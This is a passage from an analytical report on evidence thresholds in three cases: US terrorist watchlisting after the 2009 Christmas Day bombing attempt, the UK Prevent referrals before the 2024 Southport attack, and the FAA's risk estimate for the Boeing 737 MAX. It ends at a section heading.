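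The single-source rule required a second source because anyone can walk into an embassy and denounce a business rival or an estranged relative. But it treated all lone informants alike. A father has little to gain by reporting his son to a foreign government, so his report should count for much more than an anonymous letter. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the analysts didn't believe they could give such a report additional weight. It attributed this to the language of the standard, the way officials were interpreting it, "or both", and concluded that they had applied it "too rigidly".

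The embassy had asked for the highest level of watchlisting, but its evidence met the standard for only the lowest. The White House review concluded that only the No Fly List would have kept Abdulmutallab off the aircraft, so adding him to the basic watchlist on his father's word would not have directly stopped him from boarding.

### What the agencies already had

Other parts of the government had better evidence. Between mid-October and late December 2009, several agencies collected fragments of information about AQAP's plans and a man working with the group. None of the reports fully identified him, and officials only later concluded that he was Abdulmutallab. The White House review found that analysts at both the CIA and NCTC had access to all of this information before the attack, and that together it would have been enough to put him on the watchlist.

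NCTC's watchlisting office did not look for corroboration. Its standard practice was to process the nominations it received, not to research them. Abdulmutallab's file needed corroboration to go any further, and no official was responsible for finding any. Under Pauker and Kassirer's model, the father's report was well above the testing threshold for a step as easy as a database search, but NCTC had no procedure for ordering one.

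At the CIA, a regional division was responsible for finding reports related to terrorism but lacked adequate search tools. The agency's Counterterrorism Center searched for the name, but too narrowly to find the key reports. The CIA did not send another of its reports to other agencies until after the attack. An FBI analyst could not open relevant files in the FBI's own systems because her computer profile was misconfigured. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had a policy not to nominate people whom its reports only partly identified.

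During December, analysts were also concentrating on AQAP's threat to Americans in Yemen. They had written about the danger the group could pose to the United States, but nobody fully pursued the separate leads. NCTC told the Senate Intelligence Committee that "no one entity within the IC [intelligence community] has sole responsibility" for connecting such reports. Two Republican members of the committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, replied in a separate statement that Congress had created NCTC precisely to have that responsibility.

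The fragments were harder to spot in 2009 than they are in hindsight. Intelligence officials told the committee that the fragments were scattered among thousands of others, and that other threats looked more pressing. A panel led by former CIA deputy director John McLaughlin worded its findings more cautiously than the White House did. It found several missed opportunities that "could have increased the odds" of detecting Abdulmutallab, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Lessons from the 2009 Fort Hood Shooting*.

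### How much of the failure was the standard?

The White House blamed weak analysis, unclear responsibility for following up threats, and shortcomings in the watchlisting system, though it said the system was "not broken". The Senate Intelligence Committee listed fourteen points of failure. This report groups them by the kind of problem, with the committee's numbers in brackets.

| Problem | Points of failure |
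|---|---|
| The standard for listing | Officials did not put Abdulmutallab on any watchlist (2); NSA did not nominate a man it had only partly identified (13) |
| Both the standard and a search | The State Department did not revoke his visa (1) |
| Searching and access | A CIA division did not search the relevant databases (4); the CIA's Counterterrorism Center searched too narrowly (6); an FBI analyst could not open reports (8); NCTC's watchlisting office did no further research (10) |
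| Passing reports on | CIA reports did not reach all the right offices (3); the CIA held back a key report until after the attack (5) |
| Connecting reports | Analysts at the CIA (7) and NCTC (9) did not link what they had; analysts neither linked nor distributed reports partly identifying him (12) |
| Collection and priorities | NSA did not pursue possible sources of information (11); analysts concentrated on threats inside Yemen (14) |

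Only two of the fourteen failures concern the evidence standard alone. The visa failure partly concerns it, because the State Department could have revoked the visa on its own authority but in practice waited for the intelligence agencies to decide whether someone belonged on the watchlist. Staffing and ownership don't have separate rows because they are part of several other failures. For example, the committee wrote of both NCTC failures that the centre was not adequately organised and had not allocated its resources properly.

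This count does not measure importance, because one of the fourteen points might have mattered more than the rest together. It is more useful to consider changing one thing at a time. If officials had kept the 2009 standard but searched properly, they would have had enough evidence to put Abdulmutallab on the watchlist and perhaps on the No Fly List. If they had accepted his father's word without searching, he would probably have reached the watchlist but no higher list, since his father knew nothing of a plot. The State Department might still have cancelled his visa because of the watchlisting, unless the misspelling hid the visa again. The failure to search therefore looks like the larger cause, though it mattered because the standard required more than the father's word.

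The two inquiries disagreed about whether the agencies had failed to share information, as they had before September 11. The White House said they had not, because the relevant analysts and watchlisting staff had access to what they needed. The Senate's findings about the unsent CIA report and the FBI analyst's computer make the White House's conclusion hard to accept for the government as a whole. CBS News' *Failures in Christmas Attack Mirror 9/11* focused on the disagreement.

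### The standard comes down

Political pressure was all toward expanding the lists. Feinstein and Bond, the Democratic chair and Republican vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in a joint statement after a closed hearing on the attack that officials had disregarded a parent's warning and that "the no-fly list is too limited". KPBS (2010) reported that the government had already added dozens of names to its lists by January 7, 2010.

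New watchlisting guidance in July 2010 kept reasonable suspicion as the general standard, but a tip from one source could now be enough if officials considered it credible. Hot Air's *One tip now enough to put name on terror watch list* (2010) quotes civil liberties groups' objection that the change made the government more likely to list people who posed no threat.

Officials also widened the No Fly List. NPR's *U.S. No-Fly List Doubles to 21,000 in the Past Year* (2012) reports that an unnamed official told CNN the list could now include anyone "deemed to be a threat to national security" or anyone who had attended a terrorist training camp. According to the official, it had earlier covered only people who specifically threatened to bring down an aircraft. This somewhat exaggerates the change, since Healy's 2009 account of the criteria already included threats to national security, but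 only if they were imminent.

The government does not publish regular totals, so the growth of the lists has to be pieced together from occasional disclosures. Officials gave the 2009 figures below around the time of the attack, and the 2016 figures come from Senator Feinstein's office. NCTC's *TIDE Fact Sheet* has the database total for 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* has the totals for 2020 and 2023, with the 2023 total taken from media reports. The last figure is a count by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, cited in Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*.

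| Date | TIDE | Watchlist | No Fly List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2009 | about 550,000 | about 400,000 | fewer than 4,000 |
| February 2012 | – | – | about 21,000 |
| December 2012 | over 875,000 | – | – |
| June 2016 | – | about 1 million | about 81,000 |
| October 2020 | about 2.5 million | – | – |
| End of 2023 | – | about 2 million | – |
| January 2025 | – | over 1 million | – |

The last two watchlist figures are hard to reconcile. One may be a count of identities and the other a count of people, or the press figure may be wrong.

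The new rules do not account for the whole increase. TIDE has a lower standard for entry than the watchlist, so its growth mainly reflects how much information agencies submitted. The rise of Islamic State after 2013 also gave them many new names to submit. The No Fly List had already reached 20,000 in 2004, according to MPR News' *US No-Fly list doubles in 1 year* (2012), so part of its later increase reversed an earlier cut.

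The best evidence that the policy itself added names is *Terrorist Watchlist* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. After the attack, agencies reviewed people already in government databases and moved some of them onto the watchlist, or from the watchlist to the lists for air passengers. The number of American citizens and permanent residents on the No Fly List more than doubled. Since the government already had files on many of these people, the increase probably came more from reassessing old evidence than from new threats.

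### What the larger lists cost

Travellers who are not on the lists may still face extra screening if their names resemble listed ones, because TIDE and many of the screening systems that rely on it match names. GAO found that this had become less likely since the government took over passenger checks from the airlines under a programme called Secure Flight. That improvement offset part of the harm from longer lists, but it did not help people whom officials had listed by mistake.

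Some of those mistakes have nothing to do with evidence, so a stricter standard would not prevent them. In 2004 an FBI agent ticked the wrong boxes on a form and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on the No Fly List. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport the following January. She sued in 2006, and the government fought the lawsuit until a federal judge ruled for her in 2014. Her case illustrates F, the harm of a false alarm, when the person affected cannot find out what went wrong.

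The ordinary remedy is the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. For years, Americans who complained of being refused boarding received a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were listed. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon ruled that this process violated the constitutional right to due process. Since 2015, citizens and permanent residents who have been refused boarding can learn whether they are on the No Fly List, and may get an unclassified summary of the reasons. Foreigners, who make up nearly all of the list, cannot find out whether they are listed, and neither can Americans who are only on the wider watchlist. In *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that the delays these Americans face at airports and borders are not severe enough to support a due-process claim.

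Even a lawsuit over the No Fly List can take more than a decade. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said that FBI agents in Sudan told him he was on the list and offered to remove him if he became an informant. He sued in 2013. The government removed him in 2016 without giving a reason, then argued that the case was moot. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The government had declared that it would not relist him based on the information it then had, but the Court held that it might still relist him if he did the same things again. The Court did not decide whether the original listing was lawful.

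These lawsuits cannot show how many listings are wrong, because most people on the watchlist are abroad and never learn they are listed. An outside body with access to the secret files is better able to find out. The Oversight Board's report on the watchlist, published on January 23, 2025, put the number of Americans on it at about 6,000 and recommended changes to make it more accurate. Just Security argued that the findings called for a much bigger overhaul. The board is now in a weak position to push for either. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that all but one of its members were removed in 2025.

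### Did the lower standard prevent attacks?

No public evidence shows that the watchlist changes made after the December 2009 attack stopped more people who intended harm. GAO reported in 2012 that, since the attack, airlines had turned away more passengers, border officials had kept hundreds more watchlisted foreigners from boarding flights to the United States, and the State Department had revoked hundreds of visas. Officials were using the lists more, but these numbers don't measure how many of the people affected intended harm. GAO also found that the government had not committed to assessing the results routinely, and recommended that it do so.

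The lack of evidence that the change prevented attacks is only weak evidence that it didn't, because prevented attacks seldom leave a trace and secrecy may hide those that do. But the government could test the change without revealing names. It could count how many of the people it listed on a single tip after July 2010 later turned out to have links to terrorism, and how many it removed as mistakes. Because such links are so rare, even a useful rule would produce many more mistakes than correct listings, so the results would have to be weighed against the harm to people wrongly listed.

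Officials have also disputed that longer lists make real threats harder to find. Less than three weeks after an attack by a man listed in TIDE, one official told The Washington Times (2013) that the database was "absolutely not unwieldy", because analysts had software to sort through it.

In 2011 Russian intelligence warned the FBI and the CIA about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, a Chechen immigrant living near Boston. According to a 2014 inquiry by the inspectors general of four agencies, the CIA passed the Russian information to NCTC, which this time added him to the watchlist on the basis of a lone foreign tip. But the entry had a variant spelling of his surname and the wrong dates of birth. Tsarnaev flew to Russia in January 2012 and returned in July, and border officers let him in without sending him for further questioning. In April 2013 he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three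 people.

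## 2019 to 2024: the three Prevent referrals before the Southport attack

On July 29, 2024, 17-year-old Axel Rudakubana attacked a children's dance and yoga class in Southport, a seaside town in north-west England. He killed three girls, Bebe King, Elsie Dot Stancombe and Alice da Silva Aguiar, and wounded eight other children and two adults. Schools had referred him to Prevent three times when he was 13 and 14, and counter-terrorism police had closed the case each time.

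Prevent mostly offers help to people who might be drawn into terrorism, whereas the American watchlist imposes restrictions. A mistaken referral therefore does less harm than a mistaken listing. Under the decision rule, a referral should need less evidence, and Prevent's written rules did require less.

### Prevent and its six thresholds

Anyone can refer a person to Prevent, though usually a teacher, doctor or social worker does. The police screen the referral and may pass it to Channel, a panel that each local authority must run. Police officers, social workers, teachers and health staff sit on the panel, which meets monthly and can offer support such as mentoring or mental health care. The person can refuse the support.

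After the attack, the government reviewed this process from end to end. The Home Office's *Prevent Thresholds Review* (2025) divides it into six decisions.

| Threshold | Who decides | The question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice, check, share | A teacher, doctor or other professional | Could this person be on a path to terrorism? |
| 2. Intelligence assessment | A police intelligence unit | Is anyone already investigating the person? |
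| 3. Gateway assessment | Counter-terrorism case officers | Is there "reason to suspect" a risk of radicalisation? |
| 4. Section 36 decision | Case officers, after asking other agencies for information | Are there "reasonable grounds to believe" that the person is vulnerable to being drawn into terrorism? |
| 5. Channel acceptance | The Channel panel | Can Channel reduce that vulnerability? |
| 6. Channel closure | The Channel panel | Has the risk fallen far enough to end the support? |

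Section 36 of the Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015 allows the police or a council to refer someone to a panel. The gateway test requires an officer to suspect that the person is at risk of being drawn into terrorism, while section 36 requires the officer to believe it. Section 36 is stricter because an officer can suspect something while thinking it unlikely, but needs firmer grounds to believe it. Neither test requires proof of a link to terrorism.

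The rules also favour keeping a doubtful case open. According to the Home Office's *Prevent learning review* (2025), which examined the police files on Rudakubana, an officer who closes a case at the gateway must hold a "reasonable belief" that it raises no Prevent issue. An officer who is unsure should therefore keep the case open. Under current guidance for schools and hospitals, it is far better to receive referrals that come to nothing than to miss someone who needs help. That is a much lower threshold for reporting than the one OpenAI was using in 2025 to decide when to tell the police about its users.

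### The first referral, December 2019

In October 2019, Range High School expelled Rudakubana for bringing in a knife, and he moved to the Acorns School in Ormskirk. A teacher there referred him to Prevent on December 5. He had admitted taking a knife to Range High ten times. At Acorns, he had looked up American school shootings during a computing lesson and asked for a picture of a severed head in an art lesson. Six days after the referral, he went back to Range High with a knife and a hockey stick and attacked a pupil with the stick, and police arrested him.

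At a meeting with other agencies on December 17, Merseyside Police told the case officer that Rudakubana had intended to finish his victim off with the knife, and that a relative's remarks suggested he had a "hit list" of three people. The gateway assessment of December 23 added that he had approved of the terrorist attack on the "MEN", probably the 2017 bombing of the Manchester Arena. The officer recorded that Rudakubana had the capability and intent to hurt people and that it was unclear whether he had an ideology.

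The officer could have sent the case to Channel at that point, but the officer and a supervisor kept it within the police, in what Prevent calls a police-led partnership, so that officers could visit the boy at home. The learning review considered this move unnecessary because the policy discouraged visits during the initial assessment but allowed them as an exception.

Two officers visited Rudakubana on January 3, 2020. He told them that a news article had led him to the material on shootings, and that he had carried weapons because other pupils bullied him. He expressed no extremist views. The learning review found that his account of the searches "lacked credibility" and that somebody should have checked it. Officers could have compared it with the school's record of his browsing and the contents of his devices, which Merseyside Police had seized. They marked the case for closure on January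 15 and closed it on January 31, and there is no record that they had seen either source.

The browsing record would have been useful. The Southport Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Sir Adrian Fulford, found that the school had kept his searches from one day, November 15, 2019. They showed that he had opened an article about a school shooting and was preoccupied with graphic injuries. They also disproved his claims that he had only looked at what other pupils looked at or followed links they sent him. No police force received the record until after the 2024 attack. Merseyside Police did examine his devices, but used very few search terms, and the result was inconclusive.

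The officers had also planned to refer him to a Vulnerability Support Hub, where mental health staff advise counter-terrorism police. Prevent Watch, a group critical of the programme, treats this referral as having happened, but the hub has no record of receiving it.

The files record the reason for closure as "no CT/DE concerns", meaning counter-terrorism or domestic extremism. The police intelligence unit used a similar label, "CT/DE relevant", to decide whether to store an item on its computer system, and it set a fairly high standard to avoid overloading the system. On January 8 the unit also advised that the case could be closed, although that was not its decision. According to the learning review, the case officers may have misread the unit's label as a finding that the boy posed no terrorist risk. If so, a threshold for storing intelligence helped decide whether a child received support.

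### The two referrals of 2021

In early 2021, a pupil at Range High showed staff some of Rudakubana's social media posts about Muammar Gaddafi, the former ruler of Libya, and said they might be a sign of radicalisation. The two schools passed the concern to the police on February 1. A case officer emailed the person who made the referral to ask whether there was anything else, and searched online for Rudakubana's accounts but did not find them. The officer did not speak to Rudakubana's parents or to the pupil, who might have had more posts.

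The assessment form for this second referral seems to reflect nothing from the first. Fourteen months after the hockey stick attack, the officer wrote that nothing was evident under complex needs, capability and intent. The case closed on February 17. The officer knew about the earlier referral, but the supervisor who approved the closure could not find it because the new record used a different spelling of the surname. Misspellings also hid Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab's visa in 2009 and affected Tamerlan Tsarnaev's watchlist entry.

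Acorns referred Rudakubana to Prevent for the third time on April 26, 2021. A teacher had seen "London Bridge", the site of a terrorist attack, in a tab on his screen during a lesson, and he had talked with great interest about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, MI5 and the IRA. This time the officer opened the record under a third spelling of his name but listed and considered both earlier referrals. The officer thought the school might have made a "knee jerk" referral because Prevent staff had said it could refer him again. The assessment partly reused the February form and again recorded no capability or intent. By then Rudakubana had an autism diagnosis, and the officer attributed his interest in world events to it. According to the learning review, the officer marked the case for closure on May 7 and closed it on May 10.

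The learning review concluded that the officers had largely followed procedure, but that Rudakubana should have gone to Channel. Most assessments met their deadlines, supervisors signed them off, and officers ran checks six and twelve months after the first closure, which no rule required. The mistakes were in judgment. Officers put too much weight on the lack of a clear ideology, closed the first case before they had the missing information, and did not treat three referrals in 17 months as a reason for closer scrutiny. The police had no policy on repeat referrals until January 2023, although the reviewer remembered colleagues discussing the problem as early as 2014.

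The officer handling the third referral knew about the first two and seems to have found their closure reassuring, but those closures were only as reliable as the enquiries behind them. The first enquiry had ended without the browsing record or the device results, and the second had consisted of an email and an online search. Each weak closure made the next one easier, so the reports did not add up to a stronger warning in the way repeated signals should.

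The officers have a reasonable defence, at least for 2021. Read without the events of 2019, the third referral describes a 14-year-old interested in the news. The learning review was written after the attack, so it is open to hindsight bias. It was a desk exercise planned to take two weeks. The reviewer never saw the social media posts and could not interview the officers, who had no chance to reply. The decision of January 2020 is much harder to defend, because by then the officers knew about the knife, the assault, the hit list and the remark about Manchester.

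### Was the threshold too rigid?

Even under a strict reading of the rules, officials had grounds to send this case to Channel. In June 2019, less than six months before the first referral, the heads of Prevent at the Home Office and in counter-terrorism policing wrote to staff across the country about people with "mixed, unclear or unstable" ideologies. They gave an obsession with massacres, including school shootings, as an example. They wrote that people with a personal interest in terrorism or massacre should get the same consideration for support as those with an obvious ideology.

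They wrote the letter because this was not happening, and warned against helping only people with a clear ideology. In 2017-18, 8% of the people referred over Islamist or right-wing extremism received support through Channel, compared with less than 1% of those with a mixed, unstable or unclear ideology. Some of that gap may be justified, since the second group probably includes more people who pose no terrorist risk.

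The Home Secretary has told Parliament that the closures ran counter to the guidance and that the thresholds were unclear. The first point can be true even though the learning review found that officers followed policy "very closely". The policy mostly set deadlines, forms and checks, while the letter concerned how to judge a case, so an officer could complete each step on time and still apply the wrong test.

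The letter was not entirely clear either. It quoted the legal definition of terrorism, which requires an attacker to have a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, and said that Prevent was not expanding its remit. A case officer could take this to mean that an obsession with massacre mattered only if it might lead the person to such a cause. According to the learning review, some readers found the letter ambiguous. Officials sent it by e-mail, and the thresholds review found that many practitioners in 2025 did not know about the 2019 policy updates.

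The thresholds review contradicts itself on how clear the thresholds are. It reports that practitioners "generally" understood them well and that they are fit for purpose. But its recommendations say the most consistent theme in the evidence was confusion about Prevent's purpose, which thresholds apply and who applies them. A unit of the Home Office that runs Prevent wrote the review, which may explain the more favourable finding.

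The evidence from its 17 focus groups mostly supports the harsher one. Some case officers said that they would not take a referral forward without a clear ideology. One education officer had told a school not to make a referral because it lacked one, although schools do not have to identify an ideology. Other practitioners admitted encouraging staff to "shoehorn" people into an ideology. The focus groups show that an unwritten requirement existed alongside the written test, but they were held a few months after the Southport attack and cannot prove what officers thought in 2020. FBI headquarters had similarly added a requirement for a "recognized" group to the test in the surveillance act.

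There is some evidence that the missing ideology contributed to Prevent's failure to act, although an article in Middle East Eye disputes this account and argues that there is none. The officers recorded that they were visiting Rudakubana partly to find out whether he had an ideology, and the supervisor on the third referral agreed to close it partly because Rudakubana used no extremist rhetoric. But the files also give other reasons, chiefly his autism and the support he was already getting, so a clearer rule on ideology would have removed only one of the grounds for closing the case.

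The learning review suggested studying whether to lower the legal test for a Channel referral from "believe" to "suspect". Lowering it would probably not have helped Rudakubana, because all three of his cases ended at the initial assessment, where suspicion is already enough under current guidance.

### A risk that no agency owned

The Southport Inquiry's first report, published on April 13, 2026, listed five fundamental problems, the first being that no one had owned the risk the attacker posed. The others were poor sharing of information, the use of autism as an excuse, the failure to look into his life online, and his parents' conduct. In the inquiry's view, the hockey stick attack of December 2019 should have shown every agency that he was highly dangerous. When the inquiry asked who had been responsible for managing that risk, only the youth justice service accepted any responsibility,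 and only for the period of his court order, from February 2020 to January 2021.

Each agency could defend its decision by citing the others' involvement, but nobody was checking whether those agencies were still involved. In December 2019, a Lancashire police team assumed that Prevent had become the lead agency because a teacher had referred the boy to it. Prevent closed the case in January 2020, partly because other agencies were supporting him. In March, the forensic mental health service closed his case too, without a structured assessment of the danger he posed to others.

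The inquiry thought Prevent was the framework most likely to have dealt with him, though it was not a perfect fit because its panels exist to reduce the risk of terrorism. Child protection existed to protect him from harm, and the council's family support service existed to improve life at home. A boy who might kill strangers for no recognisable cause did not clearly belong to any of them. To that extent, the problem was how rigidly each agency's job was defined rather than how much evidence it required.

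Agencies used the attacker's autism to explain away his behaviour, which made it easier to pass him on. The inquiry stressed that autism in general should not be associated with violence, but found that in his case it increased the danger by intensifying his fixation on violence and his sense of grievance. The thresholds review found the same problem with mental illness and cited the case of Khairi Saadallah, who murdered three men in Forbury Gardens, Reading. A 2024 report on those deaths found that Prevent had overemphasised his mental health difficulties. Even when a diagnosis explains someone's behaviour, it often does not make a threat less likely.

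The clearest missed opportunity was a police arrest that did not depend on Prevent's thresholds. On March 17, 2022, Rudakubana, then 15, went missing from home. Police found him on a bus with a knife, and he told them he had wanted to stab someone and had thought about using poison. The officers attributed this to a "bad mh [mental health] episode" and did not arrest him. The inquiry concluded that officers with even a basic knowledge of his history would have arrested him and in all probability searched his home, where they would have found the seeds he had bought to make ricin, a lethal poison, and the terrorist material on his computer. Lancashire Constabulary accepted that it had missed an opportunity to arrest him and had not adequately assessed the risk, according to Police Professional's *‘Fundamental failure’ by police and agencies to assess risk*.

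Carrying a knife in public is a crime in England, so the officers on the bus had enough evidence to act under the existing threshold, but they needed to know about his expulsion, the assault and the three referrals, all of which were on record somewhere. Prevent had closed its last file on him by May 2021. Staff at Acorns heard further comments from him in January 2022 but did not pass them on, and nobody made a fourth referral.

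It is uncertain whether Channel would have prevented the attack. A panel in 2020 could have obtained the browsing record and given the agencies a shared account of the danger, which might have led to an arrest two years later. But Rudakubana or his parents could have refused the support, and the inquiry found that his father in particular often obstructed the agencies. A panel might also have closed the case long before 2024. In the week before the attack, his parents learned that he was collecting weapons and still intended to carry out some kind of attack. The inquiry was more confident on this point, concluding that the attack would not have happened if they had told the authorities.

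### Widening Prevent

Prevent has received over 66,000 referrals since 2015. Channel panels have considered about 12,850 cases, and about 5,700 people have accepted support. If every referral had gone to a panel, the panels would have considered roughly five times as many cases.

The workload of a wider programme therefore depends on which cases it takes. In the year to March 2024, 36% of referrals fell into a category for vulnerable people with no ideology or terrorist risk, but only 2% concerned an interest in school massacres with no other ideology. Panels could probably consider all the school massacre referrals, but taking everyone in the larger category would overwhelm them with troubled people who are not dangerous.

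Some changes came before the attack. The 2023 policy on repeat referrals requires closer supervision, and since April 2024 officers have been able to record a case as "fascination with extreme violence or mass casualty attacks". A new assessment form followed that autumn. In an early 2024 trial of the form on 136 referrals, people without an identified ideology were less likely to reach Channel, much as before. The trial gives little sign that the form has changed officers' habits, though the sample is small and the result does not show that any of the decisions was wrong.

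The attack itself has probably changed more. Practitioners told the thresholds review that referrals of violent young men with no ideology had risen sharply and become overwhelming in some regions. Some Prevent staff had begun screening referrals before they reached the police, to protect case officers from overload. They are not supposed to do this, partly because the police then have no record of a concern if someone raises it again. Lowering the threshold at the gateway can thus lead staff to apply a higher one earlier in the process, without any record of their decisions.

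Middle East Eye's article complains that misplaced criticism of Prevent has given counter-terrorism police a larger role in the programme. The government-commissioned reviews are also cautious about widening it. The learning review warned against a Prevent so broad that it includes everyone with complex needs, and the thresholds review said that a wider programme would need significant investment. Health staff feared that a referral could stigmatise patients or damage their trust. These harms from a false alarm are larger than the official language of "support" implies, though still far smaller than those of a watchlisting.

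An earlier attack strengthens the case for doing something. *The Prevent Counter-Terrorism Strategy After Southport*, a journal article, points to the Plymouth murders of 2021. Someone had proposed referring that attacker to Prevent, but officials decided that he was not a terrorist risk because he had no clear ideology. The two cases were chosen because they ended in murder, so they cannot show how dangerous such people usually are, but they do show that the gap was not limited to Lancashire.

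The Southport Inquiry's 67 recommendations include a single agency or structure, outside Prevent, to record, monitor and coordinate work with children who pose a high risk of serious harm to others. Middle East Eye's article argues that such an arrangement already existed. If it did, none of the agencies that gave evidence seems to have thought it was in charge of it. Counter Terrorism Policing, the national police network whose officers had closed the three cases, accepted that it had contributed to the collective failure. After the report came out, the government promised to respond that summer to the recommendations that concern national government.

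The inquiry's second phase, on young people drawn to extreme violence, is due to report in spring 2027. According to the Police Foundation's *The Southport Inquiry*, Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, has said this phase may lead to calls for fundamental change to the system. The foundation adds that people disagree about whether the Southport case was unique. Police files could help settle that by showing how many children with several closed referrals later hurt someone and how many did not. The Home Office could not have done this count when the learning review came out, because only the police had access to cases closed before they reached Channel.

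## 2018 to 2019: the Federal Aviation Administration and the Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, a model that airlines had been flying for less than two years. The FAA let the model keep flying after the first crash. It grounded the aircraft on March 13, after most other large regulators had done so.

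The FBI, the watchlisting agencies and Prevent all used verbal tests such as "reasonable suspicion", but the FAA also had a numerical one. In December 2018 its engineers estimated that the fault behind the Lion Air crash could cause more than 15 fatal crashes if Boeing did not fix it. The same estimate implied a low risk for a small fleet over a few months, so the case for grounding the aircraft was weaker than that total makes it seem. The second crash suggested that the estimate was far too low.

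### The fault and the emergency directive

Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On the Lion Air flight that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept forcing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, with the FAA's agreement.

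About a week after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots what to do if the stabiliser on the tail starts moving by itself. The directive did not mention MCAS. By then the agency had decided that Boeing would have to redesign the software, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's conclusions are harsh, but its account of these months draws heavily on the FAA's and Boeing's own documents.

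The directive was meant to protect passengers only until the new software was ready. On November 27 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the software might take about six weeks. Boeing was later working toward April 12, 2019, according to Insurance Journal (2020), while the FAA's risk assessment allowed until July.

### How the FAA estimates risk

The FAA's method is called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review that Congress ordered after the crashes, describes it as a way to calculate the risk from safety problems in aircraft already in service. The FAA uses the results to decide whether a condition is unsafe and what to do about it. In simplified form, the engineers multiply three quantities:

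expected fatal accidents = hours flown by the fleet × rate of the fault per hour × chance that the fault ends in a fatal accident

They then estimate how many people each accident would kill. The method produces a fleet risk, which is the harm expected across all affected aircraft, and an individual risk, which is the chance per flight hour that a given person on board dies. A fault that poses little danger to each passenger can still kill many people if thousands of aircraft fly with it for decades.

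Engineers compare the results with numerical guidelines in the TARAM handbook, but a result above the guideline does not automatically ground an aircraft. HSToday, summarising a 2023 review by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, reports that the process is designed to leave engineers considerable room for judgment.

### The December estimate

FAA engineers prepared their assessment of MCAS on December 3, 2018, and a review board in Seattle considered it on December 11. The engineers assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, a lifetime of 30 years, and that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. They estimated that even with the emergency directive in force, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths, including some people on the ground.

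The estimated number of crashes is proportional to the assumed failure rate of one pilot in 100, so a rate of ten in 100 would give 150 crashes. Yet the FAA had no good measurements of how pilots react to such emergencies, which was one of the Inspector General's criticisms in 2023. The agency also did not yet understand the software well. It began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS in early January 2019, a month after the engineers had produced their estimate, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

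The little evidence that existed was discouraging. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that a pilot reacts in four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no record that Boeing had told the FAA about the result. The committee treats the test as strong evidence against the one-in-100 assumption, although one pilot's slow response is limited evidence. Indonesian investigators had also reported that a different crew had landed the same Lion Air aircraft safely after meeting the same fault the day before the crash. Of the two crews known to have faced the fault on a passenger flight, one had died. The engineers could expect the directive to help later crews, but a 1% failure rate required it to work almost perfectly.

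According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the National Academies' reviewers made the broader criticism that TARAM can turn engineers' subjective judgments into very precise numbers. That precision makes it easy to forget that one of the inputs was close to a guess.

### Why the aircraft kept flying

The FAA said it had believed the emergency directive was enough. Stephen Dickson, who became administrator later in 2019, gave Congress this explanation that December, according to the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019). He also said the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. The FAA had not known the final cause, but Dickson later confirmed in writing that it had known about the faulty sensor and MCAS's role.

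Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the decision on different grounds. He told committee staff that pilots "are part of the system" and that the agency relied on them to do certain things. He also said he did not know the details of the December estimate. The committee could not establish which senior officials had seen the estimate.

The short time between the crashes provides a better defence than either man gave. The estimate, which the House report describes as one fatal crash every two years, is an average for a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, more than ten times the number then flying. Over 30 years, that fleet would be in service for 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15 crashes would be one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Airlines had about 240 of the aircraft at the time of the Lion Air crash and 387 by the Ethiopian crash, or about 310 on average. Over the 132 days between the crashes,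 those aircraft were in service for roughly 112 aircraft-years. At the estimated rate, the chance of a second crash in that time was about 1.2% (112 ÷ 9,600).

In December, the estimate implied a 2.4% chance of a crash and about five expected deaths if 400 aircraft flew for the seven months until the software was ready. Grounding them for that long would have been very disruptive, and a reasonable official who trusted the estimate might have decided against it. It is harder to explain why the FAA did so little else. It could have named MCAS in the directive, required pilots to practise the failure in a simulator, and held back new aircraft, of which Boeing delivered nearly 150 between the crashes.

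The FAA was also examining whether Boeing had followed the rules, but an aircraft could comply with every regulation and still have a fault that killed people. In December 2018 Boeing told the agency that it had not analysed some failures involving false sensor readings, but said this broke no rule. A draft FAA review dated February 8, 2019 likewise found no violations.

### What the second crash implied

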